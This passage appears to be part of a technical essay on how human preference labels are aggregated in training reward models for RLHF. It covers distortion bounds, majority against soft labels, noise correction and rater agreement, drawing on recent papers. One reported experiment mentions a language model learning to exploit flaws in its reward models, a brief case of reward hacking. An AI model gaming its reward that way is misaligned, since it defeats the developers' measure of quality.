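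The distortion of a method measures how much average utility it can lose even with unlimited labels. It is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method returns, in the worst case over all populations of users. If the distortion is 1, no other policy could give any population higher average utility. If it is 3, some population gets only a third of the average utility it could have had.

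The bounds depend on the quantity

$$\kappa = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ unless $\eta$ is small. Leaving aside the penalty for drift from the starting model, Gölz and colleagues prove the following:

| Method | Worst-case distortion | With $\eta = 5$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least $\kappa$ | At least 2.5 |
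| Nash learning from human feedback | $\kappa$ | 2.5 |
| Reward learning | More than $\kappa$, at most $\kappa^2$ | Between 2.5 and 6.4 |

For large $\eta$, the distortion of reward learning is at least about $\eta$, or twice that of Nash learning.

The first row holds because different populations can produce identical labels. Suppose $\eta = 5$ and 19.9% of users have utility 1 for a response $a$ and 0 for every other response. The remaining 80.1% have utility 0 for $a$ and 0.1 for every other response. The minority nearly always picks $a$ and the majority picks it 38% of the time, so $a$ wins half its comparisons overall. Every other pair also splits evenly. The average utility of $a$ is 0.199, about 2.5 times the 0.080 of each other response, but with one label per user the data are distributed like fair coin tosses, so a developer with many responses to choose from can only guess which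 one is $a$.

Nash learning from human feedback uses preference probabilities instead of rewards as the payoffs in a game between two policies, and looks for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. In the 60–40 example with three responses, the unpenalised version always returns $A$, the Condorcet winner. If majorities prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, it returns a random mixture of the three.

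Its guarantee has a short proof. Write $\bar u(x)$ for the average utility of $x$. The logistic curve is steepest for users who are nearly indifferent, where its slope is $\eta/4$, and its average slope up to the largest possible difference is $\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12$. It follows that

$$p_{xy} - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \frac{\eta}{4}\,\bar u(x) - \big(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12\big)\,\bar u(y).$$

Let $x$ come from the Nash policy and $y$ from the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left-hand side is at least zero, and rearranging shows that the ratio of the two average utilities is at most $\kappa$. Reward learning has a weaker guarantee because it compares the Borda winner with the best response only through their win rates against the whole pool, so the proof has to use this kind of inequality twice.

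Nash learning has a better worst case, but it isn't better in every case. In the example where 40% of raters prefer $B$ by 4 units, Nash learning picks $A$ too.

When training penalizes or limits drift, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of reward learning can grow exponentially with $\eta$. In their example, most users love $c$, slightly like $a$ and get nothing from $b$, while a tiny minority wants only $b$. Nearly all comparisons involve $c$, which almost always wins, so the scores of $a$ and $b$ depend on their rare wins against $c$. If the starting model hardly ever produces $c$, those scores determine whether training favors $a$ or $b$.

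With $\eta = 10$, two users in 10,000 are enough to push $b$ above $a$, although $a$'s average utility is 500 times $b$'s. But this requires $c$ to appear in the pool about 21,000 times as often as $a$ or $b$, and telling the two win rates apart would take millions of labels.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) confirms that the mismatch causes the exponential loss. It proves that reward learning with a cap on the rewards achieves the best possible distortion, up to a constant factor, if the compared responses come from the same distribution as the starting model's outputs. When the distributions differ, the loss in a representative case grows roughly with $\eta$ times the logarithm of the largest mismatch. This is much more reassuring, but a developer who reuses a preference dataset built from other models' outputs can't assume the mismatch is small.

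Public chatbot leaderboards use the same fit. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, so the pairs of models are not independent draws from a pool. They can give no upper limit on the distortion in that situation.

### Asking the same user again

Repeated labels from the same user can provide information that a single label doesn't. Aiyer and Shao ask how many times each user must compare the same two AI models on the same task before a developer can rank the models by average utility. They assume nothing about how utilities are related between users, or between tasks for the same user. If $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models, each user must repeat the comparison on the order of $\log(1/\Delta)$ times. That many repeats are enough, and no method can work with fewer.

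To see why, let $p$ be the chance that a particular user picks $A$. Their reward gap is the log-odds of $p$, which equals an infinite sum:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The term $p^k$ is the chance that the user picks $A$ in all of the first $k$ comparisons. A developer with $d$ repeats can estimate the first $d$ terms and average them over users. The missing terms shrink exponentially with $d$, which gives the logarithm. The lower bound holds because, with $d$ repeats, the data depend only on the population averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^d$, and two populations can agree on all of these but have opposite average reward gaps.

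We can apply this to the raters who prefer $A$ by 2 units and $B$ by 4. The estimate favours $A$ with one to eleven repeats and correctly favours $B$ only with twelve.

The number of repeated comparisons needed from each user depends on the method. An obvious approach is to estimate each user's utility gap, cap the estimates at the largest possible value, and average them. This needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ repeats because, when a user's true gap is at the cap, errors can only lower the estimate, and averaging over more users doesn't remove that bias. The method of Aiyer and Shao's that uses the fewest comparisons draws a random number of repeats for each user and gives extra weight to the later ones. It must still be possible to collect a long series from a user, but in one set of simulations the method used only between 1 and 2.24 comparisons on average. It needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$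 combinations of user and task, so halving $\Delta$ requires about four times as many combinations but only a few more repeats for each.

Users have to make a fresh judgement on each repeat rather than recall their earlier answer. The method also estimates the strength of a preference from how often a user's answers change, so it can't distinguish a mild but perfectly consistent preference from a strong one.

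### When two comparisons are enough

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It proves that one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, and that two are enough to recover the population's whole distribution of preferences.

They can do this because they assume much more. Each response has a list of numerical features, and a person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. The weights form a vector $\theta$ of length 1, so everyone has the same total strength of preference and differs only in how they weight the features relative to one another. For any direction $q$, the developer can also find a pair of responses whose features differ in that direction, and a person prefers the first response exactly when $\theta\cdot q \ge 0$.

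Suppose the developer asks each person about one random direction $q$ and averages the results, counting a yes as $q$ and a no as zero. For each person, averaging over the possible directions cancels everything perpendicular to that person's $\theta$ by symmetry and leaves a fixed multiple of $\theta$. Averaging over people then gives the same multiple of the average $\theta$, which determines the average utility of every response.

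Trade-offs show how much people care, as repetition did for Aiyer and Shao. Suppose $A$ has one unit more detail than $B$ and is equally warm. Sixty percent of people put a weight of 0.3 on detail and 0.95 on warmth, and 40% put $-0.9$ on detail and 0.44 on warmth. $A$ wins 60–40, but the average weight on detail is $-0.18$, so $B$ has the higher average utility. $A$'s supporters would switch if $B$ were 0.31 units warmer, while $B$'s supporters would switch only if $A$ were more than 2 units warmer. Comparisons that also vary warmth therefore show that the majority cares less about the difference in detail, even if nobody answers more than one question.

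A single choice between two responses per person can't show how much people differ. If half the population has weights $\theta$ and the other half has the opposite weights, every comparison splits evenly, whatever $\theta$ is. Two choices from each person work because they show which preferences go together. A single graded answer, such as whether the person strongly prefers the first response, also works for almost any definition of "strongly".

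| What links a person's preferences across pairs | Comparisons per person | What the labels determine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | Win rates |
| Nothing | About $\log(1/\Delta)$, on the same pair | Order of average utilities |
| Linear utility of fixed total strength | 1 | Average utilities |
| Linear utility of fixed total strength | 2, on different pairs | Full distribution of preferences |

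The results are consistent because the assumption of equal total strength rules out the population on which Gölz and colleagues base their bound, where a passionate minority faces a nearly indifferent majority on every question. The labels can't establish whether real people fit that assumption without further assumptions. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also aims at average utility, but Aiyer and Shao describe it as relying on a different assumption, that users' preferences have a certain symmetry.

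### Overruling a unanimous preference

When each response has its own free score and each rater has a consistent ranking, the fitted model at least gives $y$ a higher reward than $z$ if every rater prefers $y$ to $z$. Any rater who prefers $z$ to some third response also prefers $y$ to it, so $y$ has the higher Borda score and therefore the higher reward.

Even this can fail when a model computes its scores from shared parameters, as real reward models do. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. Their example has two features, which we can call detail and warmth. Sixty percent of raters like both equally, while 40% dislike detail and don't care about warmth.

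| Response | Detail | Warmth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $a$ | 2 | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 | 1 |
| $c$ | 0 | 0 |

The majority ranks these $a$, $b$, $c$, and the minority ranks them in reverse, so all three pairs split 60–40. The best fit spaces the rewards evenly, 0.27 apart. A weight of 0.27 on detail and zero on warmth gives exactly this spacing. Any nonzero weight on warmth would make the gap between $b$ and $c$ differ from the gap between $a$ and $b$, even though raters split 60–40 on both pairs.

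Now suppose we add a near-copy of each response. The copy of $c$ is very slightly less detailed than $c$, and its warmth rises by twice as much as its detail falls. The majority gains more from the warmth than it loses on detail, and the minority prefers less detail, so every rater prefers the copy. But if the copies are close enough to the originals, adding them hardly changes the fitted weights, and the model scores the copy of $c$ below $c$. The unanimous votes have little influence on the weights because the two responses have nearly the same features, so changing the weights barely changes the gap between their scores.

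*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that in this six-response version, a weighted sum could reproduce the majority's whole ranking, but the fitted sum does not. Ge and colleagues show that other common convex training losses fail in the same way.

Putting two near-copies in the wrong order does little harm, but the same weights also apply to responses outside the dataset. Every rater would prefer a response with one unit less detail and two units more warmth, yet the model would score it 0.27 lower. Reinforcement learning would then keep adding detail, limited only by the penalty for drift, and ignore warmth.

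A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. Each proof constructs a dataset on which a model of a given size fails, so the proofs don't show how often large reward models violate unanimity. Large groups of raters also rarely agree perfectly. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because one response can easily be better than another on all of them.

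They also find that the right comparison data partly fixes the problem. If the feature differences between paired responses point in all directions equally often and are all the same size, a fitted weighted sum respects unanimity under suitable assumptions, though it can still contradict a consistent majority ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead presents a different fitting algorithm, which violates unanimity and majority rankings less often than a linear Bradley-Terry fit on both synthetic and real preferences.

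### The case for a single compromise

A developer could accept most of this and still prefer one fitted ranking. If a system has to treat everyone alike, some people will not get their favourite response, and the developer needs a rule for choosing who. Borda's rule picks responses that few people strongly object to. The developer doesn't have to measure how much each person cares, which can't be inferred from one label per person without strong assumptions. And if the compared responses come from the model being trained, the result of Oko and colleagues limits how much average utility the compromise can lose.

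This defence works best for choices that users share, such as what a public chatbot refuses to do. Even then, the developer would have to choose the pool of responses deliberately, since three paraphrases changed the winner in the example above. The defence works less well for length or level of detail, because a chatbot can give different users different answers. The student who needs a Pell Grant, for example, could mention their family's income, and that context would no longer be hidden.

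## Should labels be combined before the reward model is trained?

The compromise that a reward model learns also depends on how the developer records the labels when several raters have judged the same pair. Merging the votes into one majority answer can change which response the model scores higher, and it always discards the margin of the vote. It is usually better to keep the individual labels, because the developer can compute the majority from them later but can't recover the votes from the majority.

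### The same votes, used three ways

Suppose ten raters label a pair and six prefer $a$. Let $q$ be the probability the reward model assigns to a vote for $a$.

| Method | Training loss for this pair | Best prediction | What the developer loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote, then fit | $-\log q$ | 100% | The margin, the number of votes, who voted |
| Every label as its own example | $-6\log q - 4\log(1-q)$ | 60% | Nothing |
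| Soft label | $-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$ | 60% | The number of votes, who voted |

The loss from ten separate labels is exactly ten times the soft-label loss, so the two methods have the same best fit if every pair has the same number of labels. If the number varies, separate labels give a pair with ten labels ten times the weight of a pair with one, while soft labels weight both pairs equally. A developer who stores the number of labels with each soft label can use either weighting.

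If the four votes for $b$ were misclicks, majority vote works better because it gives the right answer, "$a$ wins", while a target of 60% mostly reflects the misclicks.

### Voting first gives the Copeland rule

The proof that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score also covers majority labels if each preference probability $p_{ij}$ is replaced by 1 when most raters prefer $i$ to $j$, and by 0 otherwise. At the maximum of the likelihood, a response's expected wins then equal the number of majority contests it won. The rest of the proof is the same, so the fitted rewards rank responses by majority contests won, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule.

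In the earlier example, 60% of raters rank three responses $A$, $B$, $C$ and 40% rank them $B$, $C$, $A$. Taking a majority vote on each pair before training puts $A$ on top, because it beats both $B$ and $C$. Adding paraphrases of $B$ or $C$ doesn't change this, because $A$ beats those too.

With majority labels, however, the size of $A$'s lead no longer depends on how close the votes were. Nothing beats $A$ in these labels, so the likelihood keeps rising as $A$'s reward grows, and there is no finite best fit. The developer has to limit the reward some other way, such as by penalizing large rewards or stopping training early. Suppose the developer subtracts $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i r_i^2$ from the log-likelihood, with one majority label per pair. The rewards still follow the ranking by contests won, but for the same raters, the gap between $A$ and $B$ is 1.76 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 3.39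 with $\lambda = 0.01$. A 60–40 vote on its own corresponds to a gap of 0.41. With $\beta = 5$, reinforcement learning would multiply the odds of $A$ against $B$ by about 8 for a gap of 0.41, by 6,600 for a gap of 1.76, and by more than 20 million for a gap of 3.39.

### Does one label per pair protect the majority?

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the Copeland result to explain why reward learning seems to work well in practice even though it can fail to put a Condorcet winner first. It argues that developers rarely collect two labels on the same comparison. With one label per pair, the recorded share of votes is always 0 or 1, so an ordinary fit and a fit to majority labels are the same.

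They assume that exactly one rater labels each pair of responses to a prompt, that different raters may label different pairs, and that the labels may form cycles. They then prove that if the labels contain a Condorcet winner, a response preferred to every other, the fitted reward model gives it the highest reward. If the labels form a consistent ranking, the model reproduces it. They think these results are "largely incidental", because developers collect only one label per pair to save money. They advise developers who collect several labels per pair to take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model.

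The theorem is about the recorded labels. When a pair has one label, the "majority" is whatever one rater said. Take the 60–40 population again, and let a different randomly chosen rater label each of the three pairs:

| Recorded labels | Probability | Highest fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $A$ beats $B$ and $C$ | 36% | $A$ |
| $B$ beats $A$ and $C$ | 40% | $B$ |
| $A$ beats $B$, $B$ beats $C$, $C$ beats $A$ | 24% | Three-way tie |

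The theorem holds in every row, but the response that most people prefer to each of the others comes first only 36% of the time, less often than $B$ does. It comes first even less often when there are more responses. A response that 60% of people prefer to each of eight rivals has a 1.7% chance of winning all eight single-label contests.

Xiao and colleagues base their account of data collection on the InstructGPT paper, in which each rater ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, giving 6 to 36 comparisons. If one person ranks the whole set, the fit reproduces that person's ranking. In the example, $A$ would then win 60% of the time, because 60% of people like it best.

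A reward model also learns from many prompts at once, which leads it to rank responses by Borda score again. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a blunt response ($A$), a balanced one ($B$) and a rambling one ($C$), and the model scores each kind the same on every prompt. With one label per pair, about 600 labels favour $A$ over $B$, 600 favour $A$ over $C$, and all 1,000 favour $B$ over $C$. The likelihood is the same as if 1,000 people had voted on a single prompt, so $B$ gets the highest reward. Using one label per pair keeps the majority's favourite on top only if the model learns nothing that carries over between prompts, which would make it useless as a reward model.

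So Xiao and colleagues' argument doesn't explain why reward learning serves the population well. It seems more likely to me that it does so because nearly everyone agrees on many comparisons, and on those Borda and Copeland pick the same response.

The same paper questions whether picking a winner is the right goal. If three of five people prefer one of two answers, a language model could instead give that answer 60% of the time and the other 40%. Xiao and colleagues prove that, with more than two responses, output frequencies can match all the vote shares if and only if the shares fit the Bradley-Terry model. A developer who wants the frequencies to match has to keep the vote shares.

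### More raters or more pairs?

Each extra vote on an old pair is a vote that the developer could have spent on a new one. If the developer plans to take a majority vote, the comparison is lopsided. A label carries $p(1-p)$ units of information about the reward gap. A majority of three favours $a$ with probability $P = 3p^2 - 2p^3$, and working out its information in the same way gives

$$\frac{36\,[p(1-p)]^4}{P(1-P)}.$$

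| $p$ | Three separate labels | Majority of three | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.563 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.630 | 0.413 | 66% |
| 0.9 | 0.270 | 0.087 | 32% |

At $p = 0.7$, a developer who combines 12,000 labels into 4,000 majority-of-three labels keeps about as much information as 7,900 separate labels, and only if the model corrects for the effect of the vote. The majority favours $a$ 78% of the time, so a model that treats each majority label as an ordinary label learns a gap of 1.29 instead of 0.85.

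Keeping the votes separate doesn't make repeats free, because pairs differ. Suppose a developer wants to know how often raters prefer the more detailed response, and the preference probability varies from pair to pair with variance $\tau^2$. Let $v$ be the average of $p(1-p)$ over pairs. With $n$ labels on each of $m$ pairs, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{v}{n}\right).$$

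If the average probability is 0.7 and the standard deviation across pairs is 0.2, then $\tau^2 = 0.04$ and $v = 0.17$. In that case, collecting 12,000 labels on 4,000 pairs is only as good as collecting one label on each of about 8,700 pairs.

New pairs can also cost money, for instance when experts write the prompts. If a new pair costs as much as $k$ labels, putting about $\sqrt{kv/\tau^2}$ labels on each pair achieves a given precision at the lowest cost. In this example, that is two labels per pair when $k = 1$ and four when $k = 4$.

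Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, tested the trade-off on four language tasks with three sizes of model. They gave each method a budget of 12,000 labels. Labelling 12,000 examples once beat taking a majority of three on 4,000 examples for every task and model:

| Task | 12,000 labelled once | 4,000 labelled three times | Targeted relabelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
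| Language inference | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 |

The scores are averages over models. The differences are small, and on question answering they are well within the variation between training runs, but they are all in the same direction. For the last column, Chen and colleagues labelled 10,000 examples once, trained a model, and bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples that the model got most badly wrong. In a separate test with one of the models, choosing the 1,000 examples at random gave worse results on every task.

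Those tasks had reference answers, which preferences lack. On the sentiment task, 57% of the labels picked out for relabelling differed from the reference answer. On preference data, the labels to which a model gives the lowest probability will include both misclicks and the honest votes of people with unusual tastes. Asking two more people and taking the majority would then discard the unusual rater's vote on exactly the pairs where they differ from everyone else.

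Developers who need to measure disagreement have to label some pairs more than once, regardless of the trade-off between repeat labels and new pairs. A sensible plan is to label most pairs once and a random sample many times.

### Random flips

If some labels are plain mistakes, a developer can also leave them in the data and correct the loss. Suppose a rater forms a judgement that favours $a$ with probability $p$, and then something reverses the recorded label with probability $e$. The label favours $a$ if the judgement did and nothing reversed it, or if the judgement favoured $b$ and something did:

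$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p.$$

Subtracting one half gives $\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$. If $e$ is below one half, the better response still gets most of the votes, but its margin shrinks. The 10% chance of a random answer in Christiano and colleagues' model is equivalent to a flip rate of 5%, because a random answer is wrong half the time.

Label flips shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. If 10% of labels are flipped, no response can win more than 90% of its votes, so no pair can show a gap above 2.20. The flipped labels also no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, if raters prefer $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ at odds of 9 to 1, they should prefer $A$ to $C$ at 81 to 1. After 10% flips, the first two odds fall to about 4.6 to 1, which would require odds of 21 to 1 for $A$ over $C$, but the odds in the labels are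 only 8 to 1.

The repair is to put the flips into the model's prediction. If $q$ is the predicted chance that an error-free rater would make the recorded choice, the corrected loss for one label is

$$-\log\big[(1-e)\,q + e\,(1-q)\big].$$

The expression in brackets is the predicted probability of the recorded label, including the chance that the label was flipped. With enough data, the best fit makes this probability equal to $\tilde p$, which happens when $q = p$.

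A popular alternative, conservative DPO, uses $-(1-e)\log q - e\log(1-q)$. This looks similar but does something else. It treats each label as a soft label of $1-e$, which in effect flips the data a second time:

| True $p$ | True gap | Gap in labels with 10% flips | Conservative loss | Corrected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.13 | 2.20 |
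| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.47 | 4.60 |

The conservative loss can still help keep a model from becoming overconfident, but it doesn't undo flips. Another variant, robust DPO, rescales the loss so that the effect of the flips cancels on average. It recovers the true gap if the developer knows $e$.

The corrected loss reduces the influence of labels that the model considers unlikely. If the model gives a recorded choice a 1% chance, the gradient with respect to the reward gap has magnitude 0.99 under the ordinary loss and 0.07 under the corrected loss with $e = 0.1$. This is appropriate if the label was a misclick. But the same label probabilities can arise with no misclicks, if 10% of raters want exactly the opposite of what the other 90% want. If $p$ is the probability that a majority rater chooses a given response, the probability of that label across all raters is $0.9p + 0.1(1-p)$, the same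 as with 10% random flips. The correction then recovers the majority's reward gaps and discards the minority's preferences.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) let the flip rate vary from pair to pair. Their method predicts it from the lengths of the responses, how improbable their text is under the language model, and the gap between the model's scores for them. They alternate between updating this predictor and training the language model. If the predicted flip rate is above one half, training treats the label as reversed.

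They tested the method mostly on labels they had reversed themselves, using a simulated rule based on features of the same kind. On UltraFeedback, with 40% of the labels reversed, a small model trained with ordinary DPO picked the preferred response 51.9% of the time, and their method raised this to 70.8%. With no reversals added, their method still raised accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but it didn't improve the model's own writing, which beat the starting model's 66.9% of the time, against 67.0% with ordinary DPO. The large gains were therefore on noise that the experimenters had added. Chen and colleagues found that the noise-correcting methods they tried worked as intended on artificial noise but were less dependable on real annotators' disagreements, which is a reason to be cautious about such tests.

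### Estimating reliability during training

Developers aren't given the flip rate, and some raters make more mistakes than others. *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates each rater's reliability while the language model trains. The method resembles Dawid-Skene, but it also uses the language model's own predictions to help determine which labels are correct.

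Let $\eta$ be the current estimate of how often a rater's labels are correct, and $q$ the model's probability for the choice that the rater made. The chance that this label is correct is

$$w = \frac{q\,\eta}{q\,\eta + (1-q)(1-\eta)}.$$

For a rater with $\eta = 0.9$, $w$ is 97% if the model gives the recorded choice an 80% chance, 69% if it gives it 20%, and 32% if it gives it 5%. The model then trains on a soft label, with weight $w$ on the recorded choice and $1-w$ on the opposite one. The rater's new reliability is the average $w$ of their labels, and the cycle repeats.

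The method assumes that there is one collective preference to find. Cao and colleagues accept that people legitimately disagree, but write that such disagreement is "functionally equivalent to noise" for an algorithm seeking a single preference. That is true of the algorithm, but like Dawid-Skene, it treats careful raters with minority tastes as unreliable, and here training may also reverse their labels.

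The estimated reliability provably converges to the true reliability from any starting value if the model's probabilities already match the collective preference. In a test with artificial errors, using GPT-4o's labels as the truth, the estimates were close to the true values.

The main experiments don't test the distinctive part of the idea. The datasets don't identify raters, so Cao and colleagues treat all the labels as coming from one virtual annotator with a single error rate. They added the method to four training algorithms and tested it on two language models. Win rates rose by 0.5 to 7.0 points in every case. The largest gain for DPO was on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers. The smaller model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.5% with a starting reliability of 0.9. Starting from 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 gave about 31%, so more than half of the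 gain depended on the starting value, which shouldn't matter according to the theorem.

### Soft labels and variance

Soft labels keep the vote share, but a Bradley-Terry model can represent a close vote only as a small reward gap. A 60–40 vote gives a gap of 0.41 whether raters find the two answers equally dull or each side passionately prefers its choice.

A Gaussian reward model gives each response a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, and predicts

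$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_a - r_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right).$$

A 60–40 vote can now come from a small gap or from a large gap with a lot of spread. Comparisons alone still can't determine the overall scale. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, set it with two extra labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. With thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that clears the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. If it clears the low one only 69% of the time and the high one still 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

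They compared four ways of training a 3-billion-parameter reward model on data with several labels per pair. The table gives results for two of their datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer3. RewardBench has designated right answers, while PPE consists of real human preferences. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

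| Training data and method | RewardBench accuracy | PPE accuracy | PPE Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| MultiPref, soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, Gaussian | 73.2% | 57.7% | 0.242 |
| MultiPref, Gaussian with thresholds | 80.4% | 58.2% | 0.239 |
| HelpSteer3, majority labels | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |
| HelpSteer3, soft labels | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
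| HelpSteer3, Gaussian | 78.7% | 60.3% | 0.264 |
| HelpSteer3, Gaussian with thresholds | 83.8% | 61.4% | 0.246 |

On both datasets, models trained on soft labels predicted human preferences better than models trained on majority labels, by a little in accuracy and by more in the Brier score. The majority-label models were so overconfident that their probabilities were worse than always predicting 50%. On MultiPref, though, majority labels did better on the benchmark with designated answers, where one would expect voting to help.

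The variance terms on their own added little. The improvement came with the threshold labels, which an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, supplied for the rows above. The last model in each group therefore learned from a second, stronger source as well as from the raters, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain is due to modelling variance.

Fang and colleagues also used the reward models trained on MultiPref to train a language model, and scored its output with a separate reward model. The language model soon learned to exploit flaws in the reward models trained with majority labels and with the plain Gaussian method, and its scores fell. Reward models trained with soft labels were more robust. The difference didn't appear when the reward models were used only to pick the best of several finished responses, which fits the idea that reinforcement learning depends on the size of the gaps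 between rewards.

A closer fit to the vote shares doesn't always produce better text. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares three losses for training a language model directly on pairs. An AI rater supplied the soft labels, and the same family of AI models judged the results. On a dataset of everyday plans, the usual soft-label loss classified preferences best, averaged over several test sets. But the model trained with it wrote plans that beat the reference plans 76.0% of the time, compared with 83.2% for the model trained on binary labels. The paper's own loss multiplies the reward gap by $2\hat p - 1$, where $\hat p$ is the soft label, and the model trained with it won 85.5% of the time.

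That loss gives no weight to evenly split pairs and more weight to lopsided ones. For any $\hat p$ above one half, it keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so it doesn't train the model to match vote shares. It is closer to a weighted majority vote. This may work well when the goal is one strong answer, but it gives the minority no more influence than an unweighted vote does.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of reward models instead of one, so that the weighted share of models preferring a response matches the share of raters who prefer it. If 60% of raters prefer $a$, models with 60% of the total weight should prefer it too. Each model ranks responses consistently. The developer can use each one to train a separate version of the chatbot and let users choose between the versions.

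On four datasets, sets of two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single model could by always choosing the same response in a pair. This is a weak test, because a single Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 60% vote share, though it can't supply two coherent points of view. The points of view that a set supplies may not be the raters' own, which can't be identified from vote shares alone.

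### Cleaning the data instead

All these methods take the labels as given. Another option is to improve the dataset. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, kept 26 million, and then trained eight reward models with the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

The cleaning had two stages. In the first, people checked labels under a strict protocol, using search engines for facts and running code where necessary. A group of AI models labelled further pairs, guided by similar examples that people had already checked. After each round, the researchers looked for pairs like those their reward model got wrong and labelled them next. This stage produced about a million pairs. The second stage ran without people. It used two reward models, one trained only on human-checked data, to select which of the remaining pairs to keep and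 which to send back to the AI labellers.

The smallest new model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9 over seven benchmarks, almost matching the 71.2 of the team's earlier 27-billion-parameter model. A new model with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.3, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which has 70 billion. Some of the difference comes from starting with newer language models, but separate tests by Liu and colleagues found that the amount and quality of the data both mattered. None of the variants that other teams had built from the 27-billion-parameter model, using modified losses or architectures, beat the original on average, although Liu and colleagues caution that this may not hold for other models.

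So cleaning the data seems to improve scores more than a cleverer loss does, at least on benchmarks with one designated answer per item. It is less clear what cleaning means for pairs that divide people. In Liu and colleagues' protocol, each pair has a record of how controversial it is and a written guideline for deciding its label. A guideline can settle whether a program runs, but when it is used to decide whether a detailed answer beats a concise one, the labels become more consistent because somebody has chosen a side. The automatic stage then applies that choice to millions of pairs.

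## How much disagreement in real preference data is noise?

Cleaning a dataset in this way helps if the dissenting labels are mistakes, but it removes people's opinions if the raters meant what they chose. Researchers can find out which is more common by studying what divides raters, or by asking a rater the same question again to see if the answer changes. No single percentage covers all preference data. In the study that comes closest to measuring one, experts compared answers to scientific questions. They changed their own votes a little over a third as often as they disagreed with a colleague, so most of their disagreement came from lasting differences between people.

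### How often raters agree

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters of the early HH-RLHF dataset on 63% of comparisons. In Wu's experiment, 50 new participants matched the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

If two raters have the same underlying preference but disagree on 37% of pairs, about one label in four is wrong, not 37%, assuming each rater errs independently with the same probability $e$. They disagree when exactly one of them errs, which has probability $2e(1-e)$, and setting this to 0.37 gives $e \approx 0.245$.

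Many researchers report agreement as kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

With two equally common answers, chance agreement is 50%, so 63% agreement gives a kappa of 0.26.

Agreement is somewhat higher in newer datasets. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, for a kappa of 0.43. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three annotators chose among four options for each comparison. All three chose the same option on 39.2% of items, and exactly two did on 52.5%. Any two annotators therefore agreed 57% of the time, but chance agreement is less likely with four options, so kappa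 is similar, at about 0.42.

The paper on research reports treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on its labels, but this is true only if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split. If every pair instead had the same margin, 71.4% agreement would imply a preference probability of about 0.83. A model that always picked the favoured response would then match about 83% of individual labels, because its choices would add no random variation.

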